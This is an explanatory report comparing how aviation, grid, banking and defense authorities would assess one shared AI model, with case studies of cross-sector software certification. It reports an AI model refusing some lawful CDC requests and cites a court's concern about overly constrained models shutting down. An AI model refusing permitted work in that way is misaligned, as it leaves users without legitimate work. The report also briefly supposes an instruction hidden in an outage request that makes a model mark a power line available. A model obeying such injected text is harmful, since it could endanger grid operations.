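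A maintenance assistant is outside that guidebook's scope, but a test team could use its method. As with the cruise-level adviser, the team could use conventional software to check every proposed date against the legal limit, as long as the assistant couldn't alter the limit or the inspection records. The team would need little information about the base model to make that argument.

### Pressure for speed

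In May 2025, while the department's testers were writing this guidance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of good equipment to troops. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the smaller office might not be able to oversee important programs adequately.

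Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further, setting a goal of making the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. The strategy treated testing and certification as possible obstacles to rapid fielding, and argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect AI. The department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, had opened in December 2025.

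There are good reasons to move quickly, since an enemy may adopt the same technology sooner and human planners also miss inspections. The department's own testers warned in the September guidebook that burdensome or outdated test processes could delay useful systems and make them more expensive.

But a 30-day target is hard to combine with a test that involves a whole maintenance unit and may take months to arrange. The February guidebook warns that performance changes every time developers retrain a model, and that they generally can't predict how much. The vendor might replace the model twice before the unit finished its test. A reasonable compromise would be to run a few thousand withheld cases automatically on every new version, and to repeat the test with troops when the scores fell or the assistant became able to do something new, such as order parts by itself.

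Such a board has no authority over some testing duties, because Congress has set them by law. A major weapons program can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing and the director has reported on the results. The contractor's employees can't take part in that test, except in jobs they would also do for the system in combat. These rules are easier to apply to a tank than to a chat service, which has no production line. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 also requires the department to form a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models.

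### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's push for AI also led to a fight over which uses a vendor may forbid. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

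Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical, with a 180-day deadline of September 2.

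The department had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

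On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting, to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk covered by the law, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. NY Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

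Testers could examine part of that concern by giving a model several thousand lawful military tasks and counting how often it refused. Even the maintenance planner might refuse to schedule work on an armed drone if its safeguards were too broad. But no test of the current version could show what the vendor would forbid in the next one. The majority also accepted Anthropic's refusal of the department's terms as a reasonable ground for the designation, so a vendor with excellent test results could still lose its military customers for refusing contract terms.

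Military restrictions on a vendor can also affect its other customers. For example, an aircraft equipment maker might supply both airlines and the air force. The designation that the appeals court upheld restricts the company's use of Claude in Pentagon work, but not in its airline products. The order that Lin blocked would have forced the company to choose between Anthropic and its military contracts. Even under the narrower restriction, the company might switch to another vendor for all its work, because using two models would mean testing and documenting both. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

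On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority's reading of the law gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

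## Which demands truly conflict?

A vendor with customers in all four sectors has to satisfy demands that different authorities wrote for different reasons, and some of these demands seem to contradict each other. For example, aviation authorities want an approved model to stay the same, while the Pentagon wants the newest one.

The banking and defense entries below on evidence and change come mostly from documents that exclude language models, so they describe what a careful customer would do without being required to.

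| | Aviation | Electric grid | Banking | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority judges | The aircraft or equipment with its software; for a tablet, the airline's use of it | The company's compliance with standards | The bank's management of its models | The complete system with typical users |
| Who answers for it | The applicant; for a tablet, the airline | The registered company | The bank | The program office |
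| Kind of evidence | Links from requirements to code, data and tests | Records that an auditor can check | Validation reports and comparison with real outcomes | Tests on withheld cases and trials with troops |
| Independence of the reviewer | For some objectives, anyone but the author | Outside auditors, after the fact | Objective experts who can force a change | A test agency outside the program manager's control |
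| Tolerable failure | Depends on severity, down to 1 in 1 billion flight hours | No figure for a model; the network must stay within its limits | The bank sets its own thresholds | Depends on the mission |
| Handling of change | New analysis before an approved version changes | Authorization and updated records; at high-impact sites, a test first | New validation, depending on how often and how much the model changes | Retesting under criteria set in advance; newest models within 30 days of release |
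| Disclosure | The authority sees the evidence, including facts about training data | Auditors see records; the company protects details useful to attackers | The bank learns what it can from the vendor and protects customer files | Testers seek data and parameters by contract, withhold their own cases and may classify results |
| Role of the human | The pilot decides; the crew's ability to catch errors affects the required rigor | A certified operator decides | Reviewers challenge the model; staff may recheck a sample | Testers measure whether users notice and correct errors |

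### Conflicts, burdens and gaps

Two demands truly conflict if meeting one means breaking the other. For example, a contract can't forbid using a model in autonomous weapons and also allow every lawful use.

Two demands add to the burden without conflicting if the vendor and its customers can meet both by paying for both. For example, the bank wants to rerun 1,000 money-laundering files on the assistant, and the army wants a maintenance unit to try the planner for a month. Both tests can go ahead because neither interferes with the other.

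A gap is an issue that no authority addresses. If the bank discovers that the model has started reading 03/04 as April 3, no rule in the four sectors requires the bank to tell the grid operator, which may rely on the same model for outage dates.

Some demands that appear to conflict concern different things, such as the model and the server that runs it, so the vendor can meet both with extra work.

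### Frozen models and security patches

Grid companies have to look for new security patches at least every 35 days. This need not conflict with aviation's fixed versions, because ordinary security patches change only the servers, operating systems and network programs that run a hosted model, not its file of parameters.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, explains that a deployed Claude model can't change by itself, and that Anthropic can't update it like conventional software but has to train a new model to replace it. A vendor can therefore patch its servers every month without changing the model's parameters.

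The aircraft equipment maker would still have extra work, because EASA expects an analysis of any change to the platform that runs an approved model. One round of patches every 35 days would mean about ten analyses a year. To make them easier, the vendor could switch off the model's randomness, replay a few thousand recorded requests after each patch and compare the answers with the earlier ones.

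A true conflict can arise when the weakness is in the model itself. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an outage request to mark a line as available, and the model follows it. If the vendor retrains the model to resist such instructions, the grid company gets a safer model, but the equipment maker gets one that nobody has approved. The vendor can't satisfy both customers with one shared copy.

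Even then, the grid company could use the dated plan that CIP-007 allows in place of a patch, and remove free text from requests before they reach the model. That might give the equipment maker a few more months.

### Shared and withheld test data

Aviation requires developers to trace requirements to tests, so developers know what the tests are, while military testers withhold some of theirs. A vendor can meet both demands because the Department of Defense calls for a shared test set as well as a withheld one. For example, the vendor could trace its requirements to 5,000 shared cases while the testers withheld another 2,000.

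Testing a hosted model could expose the withheld test cases to the vendor, but the armed forces can avoid this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see the prompts the defense department gives Claude. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor.

Withholding test cases creates extra work when the model fails some of them and the vendor asks which ones. Suppose testers reveal 40 failed cases after each new version so that the vendor can correct the problem. If a version arrived every six weeks, they would reveal about 350 of their 2,000 cases a year and have to write as many new ones. More frequent releases would add to this work, but the two demands remain compatible.

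### Classified findings

Suppose military testers find that the maintenance planner confuses the letter O with zero in long part numbers and so postpones the wrong inspections. They classify the finding because it reveals which aircraft may be unfit to fly. The same base model reads account numbers at the bank, whose contract requires the vendor to report known faults promptly.

The vendor may never hear about the fault. Anthropic, for example, can't directly see how the department uses its models. Claude Gov, the company's version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. A vendor that doesn't know about a fault can't warn the bank, though it breaks no promise to the bank by staying silent.

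The demands truly conflict if the vendor knows about a fault that it isn't allowed to disclose to other customers, because it then can't keep a promise to tell the bank about every fault it knows of. Some employees of a vendor like Anthropic could learn about such faults. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback on new models, and it received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

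The contract could make an exception for classified information, though the bank would then know it might never hear about some faults. It would be better for the department to release a short description of the fault that left out the aircraft, such as "confuses O and 0 in codes longer than ten characters". But the department would decide, and it might refuse if even that much could help an enemy.

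Banks and grid companies also have secrets, but they can usually remove a customer's name or a network address and still describe the fault. Giving the armed forces their own version of the model wouldn't solve the problem, because the fault may come from training that all versions share.

### Limits on use

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause truly conflicted with Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because one contract couldn't include both. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, neither ban had hindered the armed forces' use of its models.

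This conflict doesn't have to affect the other sectors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the limits for military users were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A vendor can also offer each customer different terms. Anthropic's military terms, for example, permitted offensive cyber operations.

The federal appeals court in Washington was less willing to separate the contract from the model. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A copy that the vendor can't alter would protect the department only until it wanted a newer version.

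A limit on use can also show a customer where the evidence ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that, based on the model's training and testing, the company didn't believe Claude was safe for lethal autonomous warfare. Aviation engineers set a similar limit when they define the conditions in which a network has to work. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider further analysis before extending a model beyond its original purpose.

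No set of tests could cover every lawful use of a general model. An "any lawful use" clause gives the department the right to choose a use, but the program office still needs evidence that the model can do the job. A vendor that accepted the clause could list the uses it had not tested, and military testers could recommend against fielding the model for those uses.

### When the vendor replaces the model

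If a vendor releases a new model but keeps the old one running, customers can switch when they are ready. They have less choice if the vendor shuts the old model down.

Suppose the vendor in the example releases a model on October 1 and plans to switch it off six weeks later, on November 12, the day it releases the successor.

| Customer | What it must redo | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
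| Airline or equipment maker | For a tablet, the hazard assessment and tests of the advice; for installed equipment, the approval evidence too | For a tablet, the airline, within its FAA authorization; for installed equipment, the FAA | Perhaps several weeks for a tablet; probably months for installed equipment |
| Grid operator | For a planning aid, its own tests; for a real-time adviser at a high-impact site, a test before the change, an authorization and new records | The company, though auditors may check later | Perhaps one to four weeks of testing; records within 30 days of the change |
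| Bank | The 1,000 test files and a comparison on current files | The bank's reviewers | Perhaps one to three weeks |
| Armed service | Security tests and an evaluation of the new model; possibly another trial with troops | The department approves the model; the program office and testers decide on a new trial | A target of 30 days from release; possibly months for a trial |

Apart from the two 30-day figures, the times are rough estimates, because the rules don't set any.

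The maker of installed equipment has the hardest task. Collins and the FAA needed more than a year to agree on how to assess one small network. Much of that time presumably went into settling the method, so a repeat should be faster. Even if a repeat took only three months, the vendor would release two more models in the meantime, so the equipment maker would have to skip most versions.

The switch-off date is the grid operator's main problem. If the operator hasn't finished testing the new model by November 12, it has to run the control room without the adviser. At a high-impact site, using the untested model would break the rule that the company must test changes first.

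The bank could run both models on one day's 10,000 files. If the models disagreed on 3%, investigators would have 300 files to read, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The reviewers would then need time to judge the results and might want changes before agreeing to the switch.

A vendor that retired its old model every six weeks could push the bank into regularly using new models before validating them. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats use before validation as an exception for cases such as an urgent business need.

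Cloud providers and the defense department already test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use by the armed forces. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations.

If the department met its 30-day target, the October 1 model would reach users on October 31. They would have it for 12 days before the vendor switched it off, and then wait until December 12 for its successor. The vendor would have to keep the old model running for at least another month to avoid this gap.

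Classified networks have been much slower to get new models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret government cloud. At one release every six weeks, the vendor would have released 13 successors in that time. Scientific American reports that a replacement for Claude must pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and that users have to disconnect the old model from their tools piece by piece.

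The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude immediately. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts Anthropic's complaint that the department was banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to supply it for up to six more months.

By the end of December, the four customers could easily be on three or four different versions. The installed equipment might still use a model from the previous winter, while the grid operator used the October model and the bank the November one. If the vendor kept every version running for a year so that slower customers could finish their tests, it would have about nine running at once.

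### A separate version for each sector

Vendors usually resolve this conflict by giving each sector its own version, updated on a schedule that suits that sector. Anthropic has done this for national security customers. It developed its Claude Gov models from government customers' feedback, and the models can operate in classified environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

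Separate versions would resolve most disputes over timing. The equipment maker could keep its model for years, while the grid operator accepted security fixes and the bank waited for its reviewers. Separate versions would also make a common-cause failure less likely, since a bad update would no longer reach all four customers on the same day, but faults from the shared training would remain.

A frozen version would suit the Department of War least. The department says in its strategy that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and it wants systems built so that it can replace components as fast as commercial companies do. The vendor could supply the department with a separate version, but would have to replace it often.

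The drawback is that the vendor could no longer claim one product with one body of evidence. Versions from the same company can behave differently enough for users to notice. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov in 2025, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to enable suitable use.

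The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov's monitoring can record a risk score but can't change what the model does. A measurement of how often one version refuses lawful requests would therefore be a poor guide to the other.

Splitting the product also makes the test results harder to combine. Suppose each of the four customers tests its own version 3,000 times and sees no dangerous answers. Each can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000 for the kind of request it tested. If the versions and requests were the same, the vendor could combine all 12,000 tests and claim a rate below one in 4,000. With four versions, the vendor would first have to show that the differences between them didn't affect the result.

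How much evidence the vendor loses depends on what it changes. If two versions differ only in a filter outside the model, tests of the model without the filter apply to both. If the vendor has retrained the parameters for one sector, it can't assume any particular behavior has stayed the same.

A vendor could limit the damage by supporting fewer versions. If it offered one release a year to equipment makers and grid operators, and let banks and the armed forces adopt newer ones, it would have two or three versions to support instead of nine. The yearly release would keep its known faults for longer, so the vendor would need to tell customers about them and block the worst with software outside the model.

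### Three exclusions for generative AI

The draft aviation standard, the bank guidance and the defense manual all exclude the language models that vendors normally sell, though they define the exclusion differently. Separate versions of the product don't help with this gap.

The aviation draft, ED-324, excludes reinforcement learning, which rules out most generative AI models because vendors usually train them partly that way. None of the documents that EUROCAE lists as published or planned names generative AI. The bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI by name, and the defense manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI.

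Some programs therefore fall under one document but not another:

| Program | Aviation draft | Bank guidance | Defense manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed network trained on labeled examples to predict gearbox failures | Covered, up to level C | Covered | Covered |
| A program that learned by reward to estimate the best schedule, writes no text and only advises | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |
| A language model trained only to predict the next word | Arguable | Excluded | Excluded |
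| A typical commercial language model | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

A vendor can't avoid all three exclusions by changing how it trains a language model. If it gave up reinforcement learning, it might be able to argue that the aviation draft's exclusion doesn't apply, but the other two documents would still exclude the model because it is generative.

The exclusions also have very different practical effects. An equipment maker without an accepted method has to negotiate one with the FAA before it can install the model, while a bank can start using the model with controls it chose itself.

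The Department of War reports that its personnel deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on GenAI.mil within six months of its launch. Much of this is probably office work, with lower stakes than deciding to postpone an aircraft inspection. But the department's test manual doesn't yet cover this kind of AI.

The grid standards contain no such exclusion, because they set no accuracy requirement for any kind of model. The vendor could measure how often its model misreads a date or a part number and give the figure to all four customers, but none of the four authorities requires this.

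## Has one product been approved for several sectors before?

Software companies have sold the same product to several safety-critical sectors for years. It has usually been a small operating system, much narrower in scope than a language model. Customers reuse a large part of the supplier's evidence, but each authority still judges the customer's own aircraft, train or car. Researchers have tried to measure how much work this reuse saves, mostly by asking the engineers involved.

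### A parent standard that aviation never joined

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve before a tank bursts. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first parts in 1998, for direct use and as a basis for sector standards. IEC 61511 adapts it for refineries and chemical plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, shares many of its ideas.

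Electronic Design's *Software Process Standards Ensure Safe Transportation* asks why a locomotive and a car need different standards when critical software has to work properly in both. Much of the reason is that the sectors measure risk differently.

Under IEC 61508, engineers work out how far a safety function has to reduce a risk. Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once a year, and the plant's operator can accept a burst tank once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 5,000 times that it is needed, so it must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second highest of four.

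For cars, engineers set an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, by combining the severity of the harm with how often drivers are in the dangerous situation and how well they can control it. Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, give the example of headlights that fail at night on an unlit road, where much depends on whether the driver can stop somewhere safe. Aviation puts more weight on severity alone, as Hawkins, Habli and Kelly point out in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*. A supplier could therefore develop a component to ASIL D without knowing which aviation level it would match.

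Aviation also had its own method 16 years before IEC 61508 appeared. RTCA published the original DO-178 in 1982, so manufacturers and authorities already had long experience with it and probably saw little reason to switch. DO-178C also sets objectives and leaves the choice of technique largely to the developer, while IEC 61508 and its relatives recommend particular techniques at each level.

A general AI vendor can learn from IEC 61508 how several sectors came to share a vocabulary. But the standard isn't a route to approval in aviation, energy, finance or defense, because the FAA, grid regulators, bank supervisors and military testers don't base their judgments on it.

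### What the comparisons found

A French working group spent years comparing the sector standards. Its members came from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Safran, and from the French nuclear safety institute. *A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* (Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) compares the requirements of six software standards at their lowest and highest levels. The standards cover civil aviation, cars, space, process automation, nuclear power and railways. The paper offers some "tentative" classes of equivalence.

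By 2017, the group had found a good deal in common. All the standards set a level from the worst consequences of a failure and ask for more rigor as the level rises. All use structural coverage, and all want independent verification at the highest level, though they differ on whether it applies to the software, the process or both. Quéré and Baufreton also listed differences that would affect anyone moving a product:

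| | Aviation | Cars | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | The software as a whole | Each safety requirement | The software as a whole |
| What changes most with the level | The objectives and activities | The methods and tools | The methods and rules |
| Formal methods (mathematical proof) at the highest level | Not specifically recommended | More formal notation at higher levels | Highly recommended |
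| Guidance on lowering a level through redundancy | Yes, applied once, at system level | Yes, at any stage of the design | None specific |

The group thought that engineers could probably judge whether the highest levels for cars, railways, nuclear power and process automation were equivalent, because those four standards all prescribe techniques. It left open whether any of those levels gives as much confidence as aviation's level A. It didn't expect companies to reuse products across sectors on a large scale at system level, but thought they could share tools, such as those for safety analysis.

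Even if the standards used the same words, nobody could calculate how close a SIL 4 development comes to level A, because none of the standards directly measures how much the software contributes to an accident. Most of their criteria concern things such as whether developers reviewed the requirements or reached a certain coverage, which relate only indirectly to safety.

Hawkins and colleagues looked instead for the argument that all the standards share. They proposed four principles, plus one that applies to the other four, as a reference model for certification across sectors:

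1. Developers define safety requirements that address the software's part in system hazards. Some infusion pumps read one keystroke as several, so that a nurse who entered 10 milliliters an hour could get 100.
2. They preserve the intent of those requirements as they add detail.
3. They show that the software satisfies the requirements.
4. They identify and deal with hazardous behavior that the requirements did not foresee.
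5. (Called "4+1".) The confidence they establish in all of this matches the software's contribution to risk.

An accident at Warsaw in 1993 shows why the second principle matters. An Airbus A320 was supposed to deploy its spoilers and thrust reversers only on the ground. In simplified form, the detailed requirements let the spoilers deploy if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers could deploy only if the weight condition was met. The aircraft landed banked to one side on a very wet runway, so one gear carried too little weight and the wheel on the ground skidded instead of spinning up. The software did what the engineers had specified, but the aircraft did not slow down in time, and two people died.

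The British nuclear power station Sizewell B illustrates the "4+1" principle. A separate hard-wired system backs up its computerized protection system, so the software needed less assurance than it would have needed alone. A supplier can't know how much assurance the same program needs in another plant until it knows whether that plant has such a backup.

The standards cover these principles unevenly. They all require traceability, but Hawkins and colleagues found them weaker on checking that a detailed requirement keeps its original intent, and weakest on analyzing the software itself for new hazards. The researchers also stress that the principles don't replace the duty to follow each sector's standard.

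A vendor of general-purpose AI would struggle to meet the first principle even before testing. "Read dates correctly" is a useful requirement for a base model, but it becomes a safety requirement only when someone knows that a wrong date could take two power lines out of service at the same time.

### Moving a computer from trains to aircraft

OPENCOSS was a European research project on reusing safety evidence within and between sectors. It began in October 2011 with a budget of €8.4 million for three and a half years, according to OPENCOSS's *Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems* (2021). In its best-documented case, engineers prepared a railway execution platform (a computing unit and its operating system) for use in aircraft. The platform's existing documents were written for the railway standard EN 50128, and it needed a set that would satisfy the aviation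 standard DO-178C.

Ruiz, Larrucea and colleagues (2015), in *An Industrial Experience in Cross Domain Assurance Projects*, describe the method in four steps:

1. They entered both standards into a software tool in the same format.
2. They compared the standards item by item and recorded which activities and documents matched.
3. They traced the railway objectives to aviation objectives and used the matches to build a combined set of requirements.
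4. They identified what was missing and listed the extra work needed to fill the gaps.

Of the items compared, 27.75% matched fully, 53% matched partly and 19.23% had no counterpart. These are shares of the standards' requirements. They don't mean that 28% of the platform's documents could go to an aviation authority unchanged, because matching a test report to the right objective doesn't improve the report.

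Some gaps arose because the sectors divide the work differently. EN 50128 sets out roles and responsibilities that have no equivalent in DO-178C. It also covers validation and maintenance of the software, which aviation handles at the level of the aircraft or system. Aviation reviewers care about transition criteria (the conditions for moving from one stage of development to the next) and look closely at derived requirements, which developers add during design. A railway supplier may have done sensible work on both without keeping the records that an aviation reviewer expects.

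The savings are harder to interpret. Ruiz and colleagues put them at 26.95% of effort "based on our experience" and at 54.4% with their method and tool. They also estimated that the method could affect 41.5% of the total assurance effort. The 54.4% saving presumably applies only to that part, because a method can't save more work than it affects. The overall saving would then be about 23%.

The estimates come from the approach's developers at the research center Tecnalia and from Thales Avionics, which had the platform, so they are informed but not independent. They also come from a single case, and the paper reports that a dossier was prepared for certification, not that an aviation authority accepted it. *Reuse of safety certification artefacts across standards and domains* (Ruiz, Juez Uriagereka and colleagues, 2017) is a later account of reusing an execution platform between the same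 two sectors. Based on validation with practitioners, it concludes that the approach can reduce costs and calls it promising.

A German project, VirtuOS, reached a more optimistic conclusion about moving software from aviation to cars. According to eeNews Europe's *DO-178 software reuse in the ISO 26262 domain reduces cost*, the team found that almost all the material produced for DO-178 could be reused under ISO 26262. The direction of the move may explain part of the difference, since aviation demands especially thorough records of the development process. But the team included OpenSynergy, a software company, and "almost all" is too imprecise to compare with 27.75%.

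### Eleven more case studies

The AMASS project, which ran from April 2016 to March 2019, built on OPENCOSS and several other European projects. Its 29 partners aimed to show that the effort of assuring complex systems could be cut by 50% and the cost of recertifying products by 40%, according to de la Vara, Parra and colleagues in *AMASS*. The partners developed free tools for managing standards, evidence and assurance cases, and tried them in 11 industrial case studies.

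Whether they reached those targets is unclear. De la Vara and colleagues report only that achievement varied from case to case. The project's final summary, CORDIS's *Architecture-driven, Multi-concern and Seamless Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, states that the partners quantified their results by benchmarking, but gives no percentages. (CORDIS is the European Union's service for publishing research results.)

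*Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (de la Vara, Ruiz and Blondelle, 2020) contains the fullest evaluation. After trying the tools, practitioners filled in a table of benefits and possible improvements. They named 31 benefits, but only two concerned reuse, and each of those came from a single case study. One was at Schneider Electric, which had used the tools for a device that carries out commands in electrical substations.

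Only one of the 24 scenarios explicitly involved moving evidence between sectors. In that scenario, Honeywell tried to reuse material from automotive technology in avionics, but its practitioners did not report reuse as a benefit. De la Vara and colleagues called the shortage of reuse benefits surprising. They wondered whether the tools were too basic for industry's needs or too advanced for its current practices, and said the choice of case studies could also have affected the result.

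They also acknowledged that companies rarely have data precise enough to show a cost reduction directly. To be sure of the difference, a company would have to certify the same product twice, with and without the method, and few would pay for that. The two projects therefore support the claim that engineers can map one standard onto another and find the map useful, but give much weaker support to any particular percentage reduction in cost.

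Tools have probably been easier to share across sectors than products. Ruiz and colleagues note that SafeCer, an earlier European project, focused its cross-sector case studies on tool qualification, where the standards overlap heavily. *Enabling Cross-domain Reuse of Tool Qualification Certification Artefacts*, by Gallina, Kashiyarandi and colleagues, describes work on reusing that evidence between standards such as DO-178C and IEC 61508. A program that checks code for errors does much the same job whether the code will run in a train or an aircraft, so less of its evidence depends on the sector.

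### Aviation considers a car standard

In 2019, the FAA and EASA set up a task force with industry to decide how aviation could judge another sector's development standard. The task force extracted 20 criteria from aviation's standards and called them the "Abstraction Layer". One criterion is that developers have a process for detecting unintended functions.

The task force tried the criteria on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Duvivier (2024), in *Webinar Task Force SW&AEH "Abstraction Layer"*, presents the trial as a proof of concept and says the assessment was incomplete. The task force expected no outside standard to meet all the criteria. Reviewers would have to record the gaps and might limit a standard's use to, for example, hardware or levels C and D.

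Even a good result would only start the process. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) proposes a feasibility phase with real components, then pilot certification projects, and only then joint guidance that recognizes the standard, with instructions for filling its gaps. The authorities want components from more than one supplier so that they don't credit the standard for what is due to one company's good practices.

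In May 2024, Collins Aerospace, which also developed the cruise-level network, was working on equipment for a level D function. It wanted to use software and hardware from an automotive supplier that had already shown compliance with ISO 26262. Without credit for that work, Collins would have had to reconstruct aviation documents from a finished component, which is slow and expensive. It was still trying to get access to the supplier's data, and it warned in its presentation that evidence good enough for cars might not be good enough for aviation.

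A general AI vendor would start from a weaker position than that supplier, which had followed a recognized safety standard and kept the records. The task force's method compares one standard with another, so it can't be used if the vendor developed its model without following a safety standard.

### Operating systems with evidence packs

A real-time operating system controls when each program runs and keeps programs out of one another's memory. In an aircraft computer, it might guarantee the flight display 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 50, even if a maintenance program on the same processor crashes. Several companies sell such a system with an evidence pack, which contains the requirements, design documents, tests, results and coverage analysis that an assessor will ask for. The German company SYSGO offers packs for its PikeOS system under aviation, railway, automotive and general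 industrial standards.

Much of the technical content carries over between sectors. For example, a test showing that one program can't write into another's memory is useful for both a train and an airliner. The customer still has to run tests on its own processor, configure the system as the supplier's safety manual requires, and produce all the evidence for the programs it adds. It also has to convince its own authority that the supplier's evidence pack is good enough for the assurance level it needs.

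The idea of keeping programs strictly apart has moved between sectors. According to CORDIS, the European project certMILS took an avionics security design that controls how programs exchange information and promoted it as a way to reuse certification elsewhere. Its engineers moved a substation control device to PikeOS and evaluated it against IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial systems. They also obtained certification for a railway gateway under two parts of IEC 62443, CORDIS reports. The pilot projects shared the design, but each had its own requirements and evaluation.

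A fault in a shared component can also affect every sector that uses it. In August 2021, BlackBerry disclosed a serious memory flaw in older versions of its QNX operating system, which ran in cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. The affected products included versions that BlackBerry had developed to comply with IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Customers in every sector then had to find out whether they had the faulty version and arrange to replace it, often in equipment that was hard to reach.

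### Components approved before anyone knows the system

Authorities certify systems, which makes it hard to assess a component separately, as Ruiz López explains in *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*. The car and aviation sectors have each found a partial solution.

In the car industry, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context" under ISO 26262. The supplier doesn't know which car will contain the element, so it writes down assumptions about the car and develops the element to fit them. One of the AMASS case studies used this approach for a component that locates a self-driving car. The supplier of such a component might assume that the car can tolerate a position error of one meter and will stop safely if the position signal disappears for half a second. The carmaker must check both assumptions. If its car needs an accuracy of 30 centimeters,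 the carmaker has to change the car, change the component or choose a different component.

The FAA's version is the reusable software component, described in its 2004 circular AC 20-148. The developer first takes the component through a certification project with a customer and lists which DO-178 objectives it meets fully, partly or not at all, along with its assumptions and limits. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues an acceptance letter. Later applicants can then claim the same credit if they use the component unchanged and within those limits.

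Suppose a level A operating system fully meets 50 of the 71 objectives, partly meets 15 and leaves six to the customer. The next equipment maker has 21 objectives to work on instead of 71. It also has to show that its use fits the developer's assumptions, and the FAA still has to approve the equipment as a whole.

Both schemes work within one sector. A letter from the FAA has no standing with a railway authority, although the data behind it may be useful there.

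The Common Criteria, a set of international rules for evaluating the security of computer products, come closer to providing a certificate that many kinds of customer can use. The developer writes a security target, a document describing what the product protects, against whom and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory tests the product against it, and a national body issues the certificate. About 30 countries recognize one another's certificates, so a supplier doesn't need a new evaluation for each country.

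Since 2014, countries have generally recognized one another's certificates only up to evaluation assurance level 2, unless the evaluation followed a profile they had agreed on together. The levels run from 1 to 7 and indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A buyer that needs a more thorough evaluation may have to rely on its own country's scheme.

A certificate also applies only where its assumptions hold. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, against a profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile, and would make only casual or accidental attempts to break in. Many organizations connected it to the internet, where neither assumption held. The certificate was accurate, but it didn't cover that use.

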